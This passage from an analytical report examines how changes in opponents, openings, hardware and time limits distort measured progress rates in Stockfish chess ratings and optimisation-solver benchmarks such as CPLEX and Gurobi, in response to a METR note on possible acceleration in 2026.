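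Some of the slowdown on the standard scale therefore comes from the anchor. As the builds get stronger than Stockfish 15, they already win most of the pairs that the openings allow them to win, so further improvement can show in fewer pairs. The pair scale has the opposite fault because, once few losses and draws remain, a few pairs change the rating a lot, and an engine that won every pair would have an infinite rating. It is hard to say which scale is more accurate, since neither is based on a natural unit of skill.

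Balanced openings compress Elo differences more. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish releases using an ordinary set of openings. Version 18 was rated 92 Elo above version 15 in games of 8 seconds plus increments, but only 22 above it in games of 60 seconds. Slower games contain fewer mistakes and more draws, so the gap should shrink. But at 2 minutes 24 seconds it was 66 Elo, which compression alone doesn't explain, and the ratings have no error margins.

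### Measuring against the newest release

Testers can avoid much of the compression by using an opponent closer in strength. Stefan Pohl, who runs a computer-chess website, plays older Stockfish releases against the newest one. *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)* (Pohl, 2026) fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 points in its November 2026 table and gives each of the other versions 3,000 games against it. Each engine gets 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move on a single thread, and one match takes five days on a notebook computer. Pohl also uses openings that favour White, who won 9,835 of the 27,000 games, while Black won 40.

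The ratings follow from the same formula. Version 18 took 45.8% of the points against version 19, which comes to a deficit of 29 Elo, and Pohl's rating program puts it at 30. With release dates from Computer Chess Index and, for version 19, from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), the ratings give these rates:

| Version | Release | Rating | Elo per year since the previous release |
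|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 June 2023 | 3811 | |
| 16.1 | 24 February 2024 | 3830 | 29 |
| 17 | 6 September 2024 | 3846 | 30 |
| 17.1 | 30 March 2025 | 3857 | 20 |
| 18 | 31 January 2026 | 3875 | 21 |
| 19 | 5 September 2026 | 3905 | 50 |

From version 16 to version 18, Stockfish gained 64 points in 2.59 years, or about 25 a year. From version 18 to version 19, it gained 30 points in 0.594 years, or about 50 a year. The rate seems to have doubled at the end of January 2026, the month METR had named as a possible breakpoint.

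The rate change is 50.5 − 24.7 = 25.8 Elo a year. Its margin depends on the ratings of versions 16 and 18, each of which has a margin of about 8 points. Version 19 is the anchor and has no error of its own. An error in the rating of version 18 counts twice, because that version ends the earlier period and begins the later one. If Pohl's games rated it 8 points too low, the later slope would be 13.5 too high and the earlier slope 3.1 too low, which adds up to 16.6. The same error in version 16 would shift only the earlier slope, by 3.1. Together they give

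√(16.6² + 3.1²) = 16.8

so the change is 25.8 ± 16.8 Elo a year. The 95% interval runs from 9 to 43 and excludes zero. If measurement noise were the only kind, chance would produce a change this large about three times in a thousand.

The true margins are probably a little smaller. Pohl's figure of 8 points is close to what 3,000 unrelated games would give, but he too plays each opening with both colours.

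Compression could in principle create such a doubling, because version 16 is furthest from the anchor and its gap would shrink most. As a rough check, counting only the wins and losses in Pohl's table puts version 18 about 85 points behind version 19, and version 16 about 258 points behind. These gaps are much larger than the standard ones. But draws don't explain the doubling, because without them the later slope is still 2.1 times the earlier one, compared with 2.0 on the standard scale.

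### An interval chosen afterwards

The 50 in the last column of Pohl's table stands out, and a test of the most striking interval needs a stricter threshold. The rate of progress could have changed at any of four releases, so the chance of three in a thousand is multiplied by four. That gives about 1%, which is still significant.

The break date, January 2026, is better justified than most. METR named it in August, before version 19 came out, and for many kinds of discovery at once, so it didn't come from a bend in Pohl's ratings. The choice of series can still bias the result. Several websites test Stockfish, with different openings, time limits and opponents. A reader who searches them for an acceleration and reports the clearest one is in effect running several tests, and no one can count exactly how many.

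### When the developers release a version

The Stockfish team decides when to publish a version, and it may well wait for a large improvement. A release soon after a big gain makes the slope before it too steep and the slope after it too shallow. Version 19 introduced new training methods and a new design for the neural network that evaluates positions. The project claims in its announcements that the last two versions brought similar gains, up to 46 Elo for version 18 and up to 44 for version 19, although version 18 took well over twice as long.

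Pohl also tested development builds from after the release, and nobody chose their dates for the engine's strength. A build of 13 October 2026 reached 3908 Elo and one of 25 October reached 3914, which puts the rate since version 18 at 47 and 53 Elo a year, respectively. The doubling therefore doesn't depend on measuring to release day, though two builds from within two months of the release are little evidence about the pace since then.

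### Irregular progress

Process noise is a more serious problem. Suppose that Stockfish's monthly gain typically differs from its underlying rate by 3 Elo, the size of the random steps in the earlier worked example. Over seven months, these differences typically add up to about 8 Elo, a large part of a 30-point gain. Including them roughly doubles the standard error of the rate change, from 8.6 to about 17 Elo a year. The observed change of 25.8 is then only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce a change at least that large about 13% of the time.

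The result stops being significant once the typical monthly deviation exceeds about 2 Elo. The earlier releases in Pohl's table look steadier than that. The four gains between versions 16 and 18 were 19, 16, 11 and 18 points, each within 3 points of the gains expected at a constant 25 Elo a year (16, 13, 14 and 21). But measurement error alone should have caused larger differences, so part of this regularity is luck, and four intervals are too few to show how irregular the engine's progress normally is.

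Over a longer period, the rate has been very irregular. In Computer Chess Index's 60-second games, Stockfish gained 61 Elo in the fourteen months from version 10 to version 11. It then gained 105 in the seven and a half months to version 12, which came out in September 2020 and was the first to judge positions with a neural network. A tester who compared those two periods would have found that the rate had more than tripled. But Stockfish then gained 117 Elo in the 19 months from version 12 to version 15, less than half the rate between versions 11 and 12. Versions 18 and 19 both brought new network designs. The gain of 2026 may be a smaller jump like the one to version 12, and it will look like one if the next few releases return to 25 Elo a year.

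### Whether METR was wrong

Next Chess Move's tests also give an estimate for January 2026, measured against the older anchor. Two builds from 1 January scored +119.9 and +118.6, each in a single block of about 500 games. Builds from 4 and 13 February scored +120.4 and +125.4, also in single blocks. The four scores average +121, with a margin of about 6.5, and the builds' middle date is around 19 January. By then Stockfish had gained about 15 Elo since September 2025, and it gained another 15 by June 2026. The rate was 39 Elo per year before January and 40 per year after, with a margin of 18 on each.

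This suggests that if progress did speed up, it had already done so in the autumn of 2025. The full test that Next Chess Move (2026) ran on a build of 26 April fits the same line, since 16,500 of the games average +132. Single blocks are less reliable. The site seems to have tested another build of 26 April twice, and a block from one run came out at +136 while a block from the other came out at +109. That gap is larger than the error margins would normally allow, so either it arose by chance or something went wrong in one of the runs.

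The two series also measure somewhat different things, because Next Chess Move gives the engines eight threads and 30 seconds, while Pohl gives them one thread and 30 minutes. The network that Stockfish adopted on 22 September 2023 made the engine about 12% slower. It failed the developers' tests at 10 seconds and at 180 seconds a game, but passed with eight threads and 60 seconds. An improvement can therefore raise the slope of one series without changing the slope of the other.

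Pohl's table does not really conflict with METR's reading, because the two use different baselines. METR compares 2026 with a 13-year average of around 50 Elo a year, and Pohl's rate for 2026 is also about 50. But progress slowed during those 13 years. The June 2026 build stood 136 Elo above Stockfish 15, so roughly 540 of METR's 675 points date from before April 2022, when the engine was gaining about 60 a year. Since then it has gained about 33 a year, and compression by draws accounts for some of the fall. A rate of 50 a year is therefore an acceleration compared with the slow years of 2023 to 2025 but ordinary for the whole record, and seven months of it would not be noticeable by eye on a chart that spans 675 points.

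METR has good evidence that Stockfish's progress has not taken off. Its chart can't show that the rate stayed the same in 2026, and Pohl's ratings are some evidence that it rose. Neither series links such a rise to AI, since the only patch crediting a language model accounts for about half a point of the 30-point gap between versions 18 and 19. A full 20,000-game test of version 19 against Stockfish 15 would at least show whether the engine kept improving at its spring pace through the end of the summer. The partial run in September hints that it had slowed again by then.

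## Chess rating series whose opponent, openings or hardware changed

Few chess rating series have kept the same conditions for ten years. Next Chess Move has used at least three anchors: Stockfish 7 in 2018 and 2020, then Stockfish 14, and now Stockfish 15. After Stockfish 7, it also replaced its balanced openings with ones that favour White. METR's Stockfish chart begins in 2013, so it must rely either on new tests of very old builds or on joining series like these. Joining them badly can make the rate of progress appear to change when it didn't, or hide a real change.

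### A new opponent

Changing the reference opponent moves the zero point of a rating series. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230422-0904*, a build of 22 April 2023 leads Stockfish 14 by 119.9 Elo. When Next Chess Move tested the same build against Stockfish 15, it led by only 41.4 Elo across 16,500 of the games. On a single chart, the engine would seem to lose 79 points. Few readers would mistake that for a real decline, but the break is much harder to see when the opponent changes at every point in the series.

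Stockfish's release notes form a series of that kind, because the developers compare each major version with the one before. Stockfish 17 gained "up to 46" Elo over version 16, Stockfish 18 up to 46 over version 17, and Stockfish 19 up to 44 over version 18. The table sets these claims beside the gaps in Pohl's ratings, where every version plays against Stockfish 19:

| Version | Months since previous major version | Claimed gain | Gain in Pohl's ratings | Claimed gain per year |
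|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 14.3 | 46 | 35 | 39 |
| 18 | 16.8 | 46 | 29 | 33 |
| 19 | 7.1 | 44 | 30 | 74 |

The developers' claims add up to 136 Elo, but in Pohl's ratings version 19 is only 94 points above version 16. Most of the gap arises because the developers quote gains of "up to" a given number. The size of a gain depends on the time limit, the number of threads and the openings, and they quote the largest. Suppose one version gains 46 Elo in fast games and 30 in slow ones, and the next gains 20 in fast games and 44 in slow ones. The largest gains add up to 90, but the total gain is only 66 in fast games and 74 in slow ones.

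Matches between an engine and its predecessor also tend to exaggerate progress, compared with matches against a variety of engines. Between versions 3 and 13, Stockfish gained 631 Elo in the project's own tests but only 379 on the CCRL list, which rates many different engines against one another. Errors accumulate along a chain of matches. If each of three links has an independent margin of 8 Elo, their sum has a margin of 8 × √3, or about 14 Elo.

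One advantage of chaining is that each comparison starts again near zero, where draws compress the scale least. Pohl's single comparison across three versions loses some of the gap to compression, so the true gain on an uncompressed scale may be somewhat above 94.

For detecting a rate change, the uneven gaps between releases matter more than the exaggeration. The claimed gains of 46, 46 and 44 Elo look like steady progress when plotted against version number. When they are plotted against release date, the claimed rate rises from 33 to 74 Elo a year, much like the doubling in Pohl's ratings. If the developers exaggerated every gain by the same factor, the ratio between two rates would be unaffected. Here the factor varies somewhat, from 1.3 to 1.6 times Pohl's gains, so a ratio of two claimed rates could be wrong by about a fifth.

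If the opponents in a rating series have changed, testers can repair it by playing all the old versions against the new one, as Pohl does. His matches between Stockfish 19 and five older releases took 25 days of computing in total, and he will have to repeat them to make the same table with Stockfish 20 as the anchor.

### Balanced and unbalanced openings

A chess position can slightly favor one side and still be a draw with good play. From a balanced opening, a strong engine loses only if it makes a serious mistake or several small ones, and the best engines hardly ever do. When Stockfish judges a position exactly level with most of the pieces still on the board, the estimated chance of a draw is 98.7%, according to a statistical fit in the notes to a September 2026 build on Next Chess Move's site. If every game had that chance of a draw, a stronger engine that never lost would score 50.7%,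 equivalent to a lead of less than 5 Elo.

Unbalanced openings start the game close to the border between a draw and a win for White, so small differences in skill decide whether White wins or Black draws. In a test from August 2025, Pohl (2025) split each engine's score by colour. That month's Stockfish build nearly always won with White, taking 93% of the possible points, and usually drew with Black, taking 43%.

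The choice of openings can change a measured Elo gain by a factor of about four. *Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1* (Kaufman, 2023) reports two matches of 1,000 games each between these versions, at the same time limit. Stockfish 16 led by 45 Elo with Pohl's unbalanced openings and by 11.5 Elo with a standard set. Kaufman, who co-wrote the rival engine Komodo, concluded that "Elo gains only have meaning now with the details specified." He gave no error margins, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 33.5 Elo between matches of this length.

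The Stockfish project seems to have made this switch for its regression tests, which compare the current build with an earlier release. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, each test in August 2020 consisted of 40,000 games, and the team used the results to chart its progress since version 11. A contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, writes that the team dropped the balanced openings with the release of version 16 in June 2023 because decisive games had become so rare that the tests were "a waste of resources".

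A forum post is weak evidence for the date, but other records fit it. A patch description in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230325-0820* shows that the developers were already using unbalanced openings for some tests in March 2023. The results claimed in the team's release notes also changed at about that time. Stockfish 16 was said to win up to 12 game pairs for every one it lost against version 15, but version 17 only up to 4.5 against version 16, although the claimed Elo gains were almost the same (50 and 46). A change of openings or of time limit could have caused this difference.

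If someone plotted the regression results on one chart without noticing the switch, progress would seem to accelerate in mid-2023. By Kaufman's figures, a version that used to earn 11.5 points would now earn 45. Progress can also seem to stall. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) gives Stockfish 15 the same rating as Stockfish 13, with version 14 just 17 points lower. Version 15 had played only 480 games, so the noise is considerable, but a reader of that list would have concluded that Stockfish had stopped improving.

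The openings in a file can change even if its name stays the same. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, someone replying on the team's behalf says the team may later filter some positions out of the current file. A tester should therefore archive the exact file as well as record its name.

Pohl has changed his openings and much else. His earliest list on the current site ran from 2020 to August 2023. Pohl (2026), in *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, describes the format he used until January 2026, and he introduced the present one the following month:

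| | Until January 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 15 other engines | Newest Stockfish release |
| Games per version | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Time per engine | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 30 minutes plus 5 seconds a move |
| Openings | 500 unbalanced lines | Larger unbalanced collection |
| Draws | 49.5% | 63.4% |
| Anchor | Stockfish 17.1 = 3854 | Stockfish 19 = 3905 |

Stockfish 17.1 has 3854 points in the old format and 3857 in the new, but this is little evidence that the two scales match, because Pohl chooses the anchor's rating. The gaps between versions are a better check. In the old format, a build of 10 January 2026 was 22 points above version 17.1. In the new format, version 18, from three weeks later, is 18 points above 17.1. However, the second gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the new scale could be much narrower than the old one, or somewhat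 wider.

Pohl also rescored the 120,000 games of his old format in pairs, and the gap grew from 22 points to 68 without any new games. When only the scoring rule changes, anyone who has kept the games can recalculate the whole series under the new rule, but after a change of openings the testers have to play again.

### Faster computers and the Swedish list

A faster computer has less effect on a match when both engines run on it, because it helps both. It matters a great deal in a rating list where some programs run on new machines and others on old ones. The Swedish list (SSDF) changed in this way in 2008, when it moved some programs from a 1,200 MHz Athlon with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz Q6600 with 2 GB.

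AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for sudden jumps in the year-end rating of the best program on that list from 1984 to 2018. It extends the earlier straight-line trend and measures any jump above it in years of normal progress. No jump reached ten years, the project's threshold for a large discontinuity. The 2008 jump equaled about four years, which AI Impacts considers notable because progress was otherwise so regular. AI Impacts took the ratings from Wikipedia and did not verify them.

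The new computers caused only part of the jump. The program Deep Rybka 3 overtook its predecessor on the list at the same time. To separate the two causes, AI Impacts relies on Grace's comparison of the Swedish list with two others, CCRL and CEGT. Both also jumped at around that time without changing their hardware, so much of the improvement must have been in the software. The Swedish list jumped roughly 120 points more than they did, and its average program also gained roughly 120 points, so both calculations give about that figure for the hardware's contribution.

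At Grace's long-run average of about 50 Elo a year, four years of progress would add about 200 points, so the hardware would account for a little over half of the jump. This estimate is rough because the best program may have gained more or less from the new machine than the average program did.

A jump in level can easily look like a faster rate. A step of height h in the middle of a T-year record raises the slope of a single fitted line by 1.5h/T. A step of 120 points in the middle of eight years adds 22.5 Elo a year, almost half of Grace's long-run rate, although the rate is the same before and after the step. An analyst who knows the date of the hardware change can let the line jump there, but this also removes any real jump on the same date. In the Swedish series, it would have removed both Rybka's contribution and the new computer's. Grace could separate the two only because other rating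 lists had not changed their hardware.

Testers can also correct for hardware differences by adjusting the time limits. CCRL's volunteers own different computers, so the list sets its time limits for a reference machine and each volunteer converts them for their own. The reference machine has changed from an Athlon 4600 to an Intel i7-4770K. If testers keep the same time limits when they adopt a faster reference machine, the engines get more computation per move, and the rating gaps between them are likely to shrink because draws become more common.

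Next Chess Move apparently also adjusted the clock when its opponent was Stockfish 7. A computer that searched 1.96 million positions a second got 24.49 seconds a game, and one that searched 2.03 million got 23.69, so both could search about 48 million positions per game. The site tested one build from January 2013 in two batches of 10,000 games. The build was 284 Elo behind Stockfish 7 in the January 2020 batch and 287 behind in the earlier one, a difference well within the margin of about 6 on each result. This was an easy case because the computers' speeds differed by only about 3%. Clock adjustment works less well between very different processors, since only some programs can use a new chip's features.

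### Joining two series with an overlap run

An overlap run repairs all three kinds of break in the same way, and testers don't need to know which change caused the difference. It takes four steps:

1. Choose several versions that cover the range of strength in the old series.
2. Score each of them under the old conditions and under the new ones.
3. Subtract the new score from the old score for every version.
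4. If the differences agree within their margins, subtract their average from all the old scores. If they don't, find a conversion that fits, or rerun the old versions.

When only one version has played both opponents, the testers can calculate an offset between the two scales but can't check it. The April 2023 build scored 119.9 Elo against Stockfish 14 and 41.4 against Stockfish 15, so the offset is 78.5, with a margin of error of about 3.3. Subtracting 78.5 from every Stockfish 14 score would put the old series on the Stockfish 15 scale, provided that an Elo point represents the same difference in strength on both.

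A second version can test that. Next Chess Move's build of 22 September 2023 led Stockfish 15 by 56.2 points. The same build led Stockfish 14 by an average of 122 points across two blocks totaling 602 games, but the error margin of about 12 points is too wide to be useful. A build from one week later is a good substitute, since Stockfish gains less than one point in a normal week. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230929-2030*, combined results from four computers give that build a lead of 125.6 points over Stockfish 14 across 13,364 games.

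| Build | Against Stockfish 14 | Against Stockfish 15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | +119.9 ± 2.2 | +41.4 ± 2.5 | 78.5 ± 3.3 |
| September 2023 | +125.6 ± 2.7 | +56.2 ± 2.3 | 69.4 ± 3.5 |

The two differences should be equal, but they are 9 points apart, with a margin of error of about 5. Converting the September score with April's offset would give 125.6 − 78.5 = 47.1, but the actual score against Stockfish 15 is 56.2.

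### When the scale has stretched

Over the same five months, the engine gained 5.7 Elo measured against Stockfish 14 and 14.8 measured against Stockfish 15, which is 13 and 35 Elo a year. Subtracting a constant from one series can't remove the difference between these rates, because it shifts the line without changing its slope.

The error is large enough to reverse a conclusion. On the new scale, Stockfish's progress slowed from 35 Elo a year before September 2023 to 26 a year in the two years after. An analyst who used the old scores until September 2023 and the new ones afterwards would instead see the rate double from 13 to 26.

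Compression by draws accounts for at least part of the stretch. The April build had already won 67% of its game pairs against Stockfish 14 but only 36% against Stockfish 15, so it had more room to improve against the newer opponent. Next Chess Move also changed the engines' settings, from two threads and 64 MB of memory for storing positions in the Stockfish 14 runs to eight threads and 128 MB now. Since the network of 22 September passed the developers' tests only with eight threads, some of the extra gain on the new scale may be a real benefit that two-thread games don't show. Part of the difference remains on the pair scale, which draws compress less. On that scale, the engine gained 17 points against Stockfish 14 and 31 against Stockfish 15.

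The simplest conversion that allows for stretching is a straight line through the two builds:

new score = 41.4 + 2.6 × (old score − 119.9)

The factor of 2.6 comes from dividing 14.8 by 5.7. It is far too uncertain to use, because measurement noise alone allows anything from about 1.5 to 7. The range is this wide because the builds are too close in strength. If they had been 50 points apart on the old scale, the same number of games would have measured a factor of 1.5 to within about 0.13. Even then, the testers would need a third version between the two, because compression increases with the lead and the true conversion is probably a curve.

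For this reason it's usually better to rerun the old versions than to convert their scores. Next Chess Move appears to have done so. It was still testing against Stockfish 14 when it ran a build of 14 February 2024, and its Stockfish 15 runs on the 2023 builds all have higher serial numbers. In those later runs it tested the September build first, then April's, then one from February, which suggests that it worked backwards through its archive. Anyone who uses only the new scores for those builds doesn't need a conversion.

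The same problem is now returning. Next Chess Move tested a build of 30 November 2025 in blocks of 500 games, and the results put the build between 105 and 129 Elo ahead of Stockfish 15. The old scale was already badly compressed when builds were that far ahead of Stockfish 14. If the site moves to a newer anchor, it should retest some builds from 2023 as well as the latest ones, so that the overlap is wide enough to show whether the new scale is stretched relative to the old one.

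## Optimisation solvers rerun on one machine

Testers can measure an optimisation solver by giving it a problem with a definite best answer and timing how long it takes to find that answer and prove that no better one exists. Unlike chess ratings, these times don't depend on an opponent, and draws don't compress the scale. A second is also the same unit every year. However, speed is hard to compare on problems that the old versions never finish.

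### What a solver does

Suppose a workshop has one machine, free for 10 hours tomorrow, and three orders to choose from:

| Order | Hours | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | €660 |
| B | 5 | €500 |
| C | 5 | €450 |

The workshop can't deliver part of an order. If a, b and c are 1 for an accepted order and 0 for a rejected one, the problem is to

maximise 660a + 500b + 450c, with 6a + 5b + 5c ≤ 10

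This is a mixed-integer program (MIP), in which the formulas are linear and at least some of the variables have to be whole numbers. If all the variables could be fractions, it would be a linear program, which is much easier. A solver uses the easy problem to solve the hard one:

1. It ignores the whole-number rule and solves the linear program. The best plan is all of A and four-fifths of B, for €1,060. The workshop can't carry this out, but no real plan can earn more.
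2. It splits the problem into a case without B and a case with B, and solves a linear program for each. These cases can earn at most €1,020 and €1,050.
3. It keeps splitting. With B accepted and A rejected, the best plan is B and C, which earns €950 and contains no fractions.
4. It drops every case that can't beat €950 and stops when none is left.

The solver works through nine cases, counting the original problem. Trying all eight combinations of orders would be just as quick, but 100 orders have about 10³⁰ combinations.

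Better algorithms mostly reduce the number of cases a solver has to examine. Orders A and B need 11 hours together, so the workshop can accept at most one of them, and the same goes for A and C. A solver that detects this can add the rules a + b ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1, which exclude every fractional plan worth more than €950 without excluding any real plan. The first linear program then gives the answer, and the solver never has to split the problem into cases.

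Every version of a solver has to reach the same best value for a given problem. If two versions run on the same computer, the ratio of their solving times measures how much the software has improved, at least on that computer.

### The solvers of 2001 and 2020

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared commercial solvers two decades apart. For each problem, they took the time of the fastest solver in each generation, which they call the "virtual best". The old generation consisted of CPLEX 7 and Xpress 14, plus MOSEK 3 for linear programs. The new one had later versions of all three, as well as Gurobi 9 and, for linear programs, COPT. All ran with default settings on an eight-core Intel i7 computer.

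To measure how much of the speedup came from hardware, Koch and colleagues ran unchanged code on the i7 and on an old 870 MHz Pentium III. One algorithm from CPLEX 7 ran 21 times faster on the i7, averaged over 33 linear programs, with speedups ranging from 16 to almost 47 times. They also tested a part of CPLEX whose old and new versions took exactly the same number of steps, so it had apparently not changed in twenty years. The two versions were equally fast on the same machine, and the old one ran about 20 times faster on the i7 than on the Pentium.

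| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that both generations solved within 24 hours | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Speedup from hardware | about 20 | about 20 |
| Speedup from software | about 9 | about 50 |
| Combined speedup | about 180 | about 1,000 |
| Software speedup per year | 12% | 22% |

The gains varied greatly from problem to problem. An old solver on the Pentium needed 411 seconds and 687,056 cases to solve one small problem, while a new solver on the i7 needed 0.03 seconds and 915 cases. Of the 339 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers solved two without splitting and the new ones solved 25.

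Some of the factor of 50 comes from how the comparison was set up. For mixed-integer programs, the old solvers used one thread, while the new ones ran with both one thread and eight, and Koch and colleagues kept the better time. Each new time is also the best of three solvers, while each old time is the best of two, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a solver that suits the problem. Developers had also tuned the newer solvers on MIPLIB, the public collection the problems came from. Koch and colleagues accept that this tuning might exaggerate the progress.

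A larger bias works in the opposite direction, because the average leaves out every problem that the old solvers couldn't finish. Of the 240 problems in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these problems, and more than an hour on only two of them.

### When time runs out

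If an old solver never finishes a problem, nobody knows how long it would have taken, so a newer solver's speedup over it can't be calculated. Koch and colleagues mention a linear program with 29 million variables that no code could solve when it was released in 2008. Solving it took 139 days in 2009 and 16.5 hours about ten years later on a much larger machine, a speedup of about 200. They describe the progress in the first year, when the problem went from unsolved to solved, as "infinite".

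When the old version of a solver runs out of time, testers commonly count the time limit as its solving time, which understates the speedup. Suppose the old version would need 1,000,000 seconds and the new one needs 100. The true speedup is 10,000, but a test with a one-hour limit gives 36, and a test with a 24-hour limit gives 864. On MIPLIB 2017, Koch and colleagues found an average speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

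To make up for this, some testers penalise unfinished problems. The PAR-10 rule counts each one as taking ten times the time limit, which raises the two MIPLIB speedups to 226 and 1,647. A hundredfold penalty raises the second to 8,125. Koch and colleagues report the factor of 50 and the 149 unfinished problems separately, because the choice of limit and penalty can produce almost any speedup.

For anyone looking for a rate change, the greater danger is that a time limit can create an acceleration. Suppose the first version of a solver needs 50, 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 seconds for five problems, and every later version is ten times faster than the one before on all of them. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the geometric means give these speedups:

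| Versions | True speedup | Unfinished problems count as 10,000 seconds | Unfinished problems count as 100,000 seconds (PAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 10 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without a penalty, progress seems to accelerate, although the true rate never changes. Each version runs out of time on fewer problems than the last, so more of its improvement shows up in the average. PAR-10 removes part of the false acceleration but overstates the second step, because it counts 100,000 seconds for a problem that would have taken version 2 only 50,000.

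### Earlier comparisons of CPLEX

Koch and colleagues also review older comparisons that used only CPLEX. For linear programs, Robert Bixby concluded in 2002 that faster machines and better algorithms had each contributed a factor of about a thousand. Three other studies compared versions on mixed-integer programs (the yearly rates follow from the release dates):

| CPLEX versions | Problems | Average speedup | Per year |
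|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007) | 1,734 | 67.9 | 30% |
| 5.0 (1997) to 8.0 (2002) | 758 | 12 | 64% |
| 8.0 (2002) to 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 | 4.71 | 17% |

Progress on CPLEX seems to have slowed sharply after 2002, from 64% a year to 17%. Time limits explain some of this. In the last study, by Achterberg and Wunderling, version 8.0 ran out of time on 732 problems and version 12.5 on only 87, so the measured speedup of 4.71 is too low. If the unfinished problems would typically have taken ten times the limit, the true speedup was about 7.8, or 23% a year. That is still far below 64%, so progress probably did slow. But the studies used different problems, and harder problems tend to show larger gains. In the study of 1997 to 2002, by Bixby and co-authors, the average speedup was 528 on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

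### Gurobi's yearly releases

Gurobi Optimization, which sells a competing solver, publishes a speedup with every major release. METR used these figures in its note on discoveries and described them as coming from reruns on the same machine and set of problems. METR lists gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% for the releases of 2022 to 2025, a combined speedup of about 1.4 times. It says progress seems slower than the yearly doubling in Grace's data.

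The last of METR's figures, 0.6%, is wrong. Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* lists that as the gain for linear programs and 8.2% as the gain for mixed-integer programs. Version 13 was therefore an ordinary release, and the four gains multiply to a 1.5-fold speedup.

Gurobi also used to give a second figure for hard problems, those that take more than 100 seconds. Gurobi (2024), for example, announced that version 12 was 13.1% faster overall and 18.9% faster on hard problems. These are the gains for mixed-integer programs in the four releases:

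| Release | Year | Overall gain | Gain on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi 10 | 2022 | 13% | 24% |
| Gurobi 11 | 2023 | 8.6% | 12.4% |
| Gurobi 12 | 2024 | 13.1% | 18.9% |
| Gurobi 13 | 2025 | 8.2% | 15.9% |

The company publishes a longer series too, which gives the total speedup since version 1.1. It covers only hard problems and uses PAR-10 with a limit of 10,000 seconds. For this series the conditions did change between releases, as a comparison of Gurobi's *Unmatched Performance*, the page for version 14, with its predecessors shows:

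| Newest version | Problems in the set | No version solves | Only older versions solve | Speedup since version 1.1 | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi 12 | 8,273 | 2,286 | 197 | 91 | Intel Xeon, 4 cores |
| Gurobi 13 | 9,423 | 2,641 | 245 | 92 | Intel Xeon, 4 cores |
| Gurobi 14 | 9,391 | 2,355 | 186 | 84 | AMD EPYC, 8 cores |

The announcements report gains in both years, but a chart of the total speedups would make Gurobi seem to stand still for a year and then get slower. Version 13's gain of 15.9% on hard problems should have raised the total from 91 to about 105. The reported total was 92, presumably because the company had added more than a thousand problems to the set.

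The added problems also seem to be harder. Gurobi (2021) tested version 9.5 on 6,292 problems and discarded those on which its versions gave inconsistent answers. Version 9.5 couldn't solve 30% of the rest within the limit. For version 13 the share was 34%, on the same type of processor and with the same limit, even though the solver had improved in the meantime.

METR's description is therefore accurate for each comparison between neighbouring versions but not for the series as a whole. Multiplying the yearly gains is still better than comparing the published totals, because each gain compares two versions under the same conditions. Time limits also distort the yearly gains less than the totals. In the 2021 slides, version 1.1 ran out of time on 1,259 of the 4,150 problems that at least one version could solve, while version 9.5 ran out on only 122.

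### How large a gain would stand out

Suppose the only question is whether the next release is unusually fast. Speedups multiply, so the calculation uses their logarithms. For the gains that METR lists, these are 0.122, 0.083, 0.123 and 0.006, with an average m of 0.083 and a standard deviation s of 0.055. The 95% prediction interval for one further release is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is 4, and t is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because four gains give only a rough estimate of the scatter. The upper end is 0.083 + 3.18 × 0.055 × 1.118 = 0.279. Since e^0.279 is 1.32, the next release would have to be more than 32% faster to fall above the interval.

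With the correct figure for version 13, the last logarithm is 0.079. The average rises to 0.102 and the standard deviation falls to 0.024, so the interval now runs from 1.5% to 21%. One wrong entry makes the test much less sensitive. A release with twice the usual gain on the log scale would be about 23% faster, which is well inside the interval calculated with the wrong figure but just outside the corrected one.

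Both intervals assume that the yearly gains are independent draws from one normal distribution on the log scale, and that the company measures all of them in the same way. Four gains are too few to show whether a very large one occurs every ten years or so. The very uneven releases in Grace's data suggest that the intervals are too narrow.

Measurement noise matters less but isn't negligible. Koch and colleagues note that reordering the rows and columns of a problem can greatly change a solver's running time. If the speedup on a single problem typically varies by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, the average over 5,000 problems has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Noise could therefore explain some of the difference between a year with an 8% speedup and a year with a 13% speedup.

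### The release of November 2026

Gurobi released version 14 in November 2026, three months after METR's note. According to Gurobi's *What's New*, version 14 solves mixed-integer programs 26% faster than version 13. This gain is below the 32% threshold from METR's figures but above the corrected threshold of 21%. Under the assumptions behind the interval, chance would produce a gain this far from the average about 2% of the time.

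However, the version 14 announcement gives only one figure, described only as an average over a large internal library, whereas earlier announcements gave two. If the 26% refers to hard problems, it should be compared with the earlier gains of 24%, 12.4%, 18.9% and 15.9%. The prediction interval based on those gains runs from 1.5% to 36%, so version 14 would fall well inside it.

The figures for linear programs suggest that version 14 was unusual either way. Its three main methods for solving them gained between 22% and 24%. Version 13 had gained 0.6% on linear programs overall and 3.9% on hard ones. In version 12, two of the same methods had gained 2.2% and 4.4% overall, and neither reached 5% on hard problems. A mixed-integer solver solves a linear program for every case it examines, so one improvement in the shared code could have raised all of version 14's figures.

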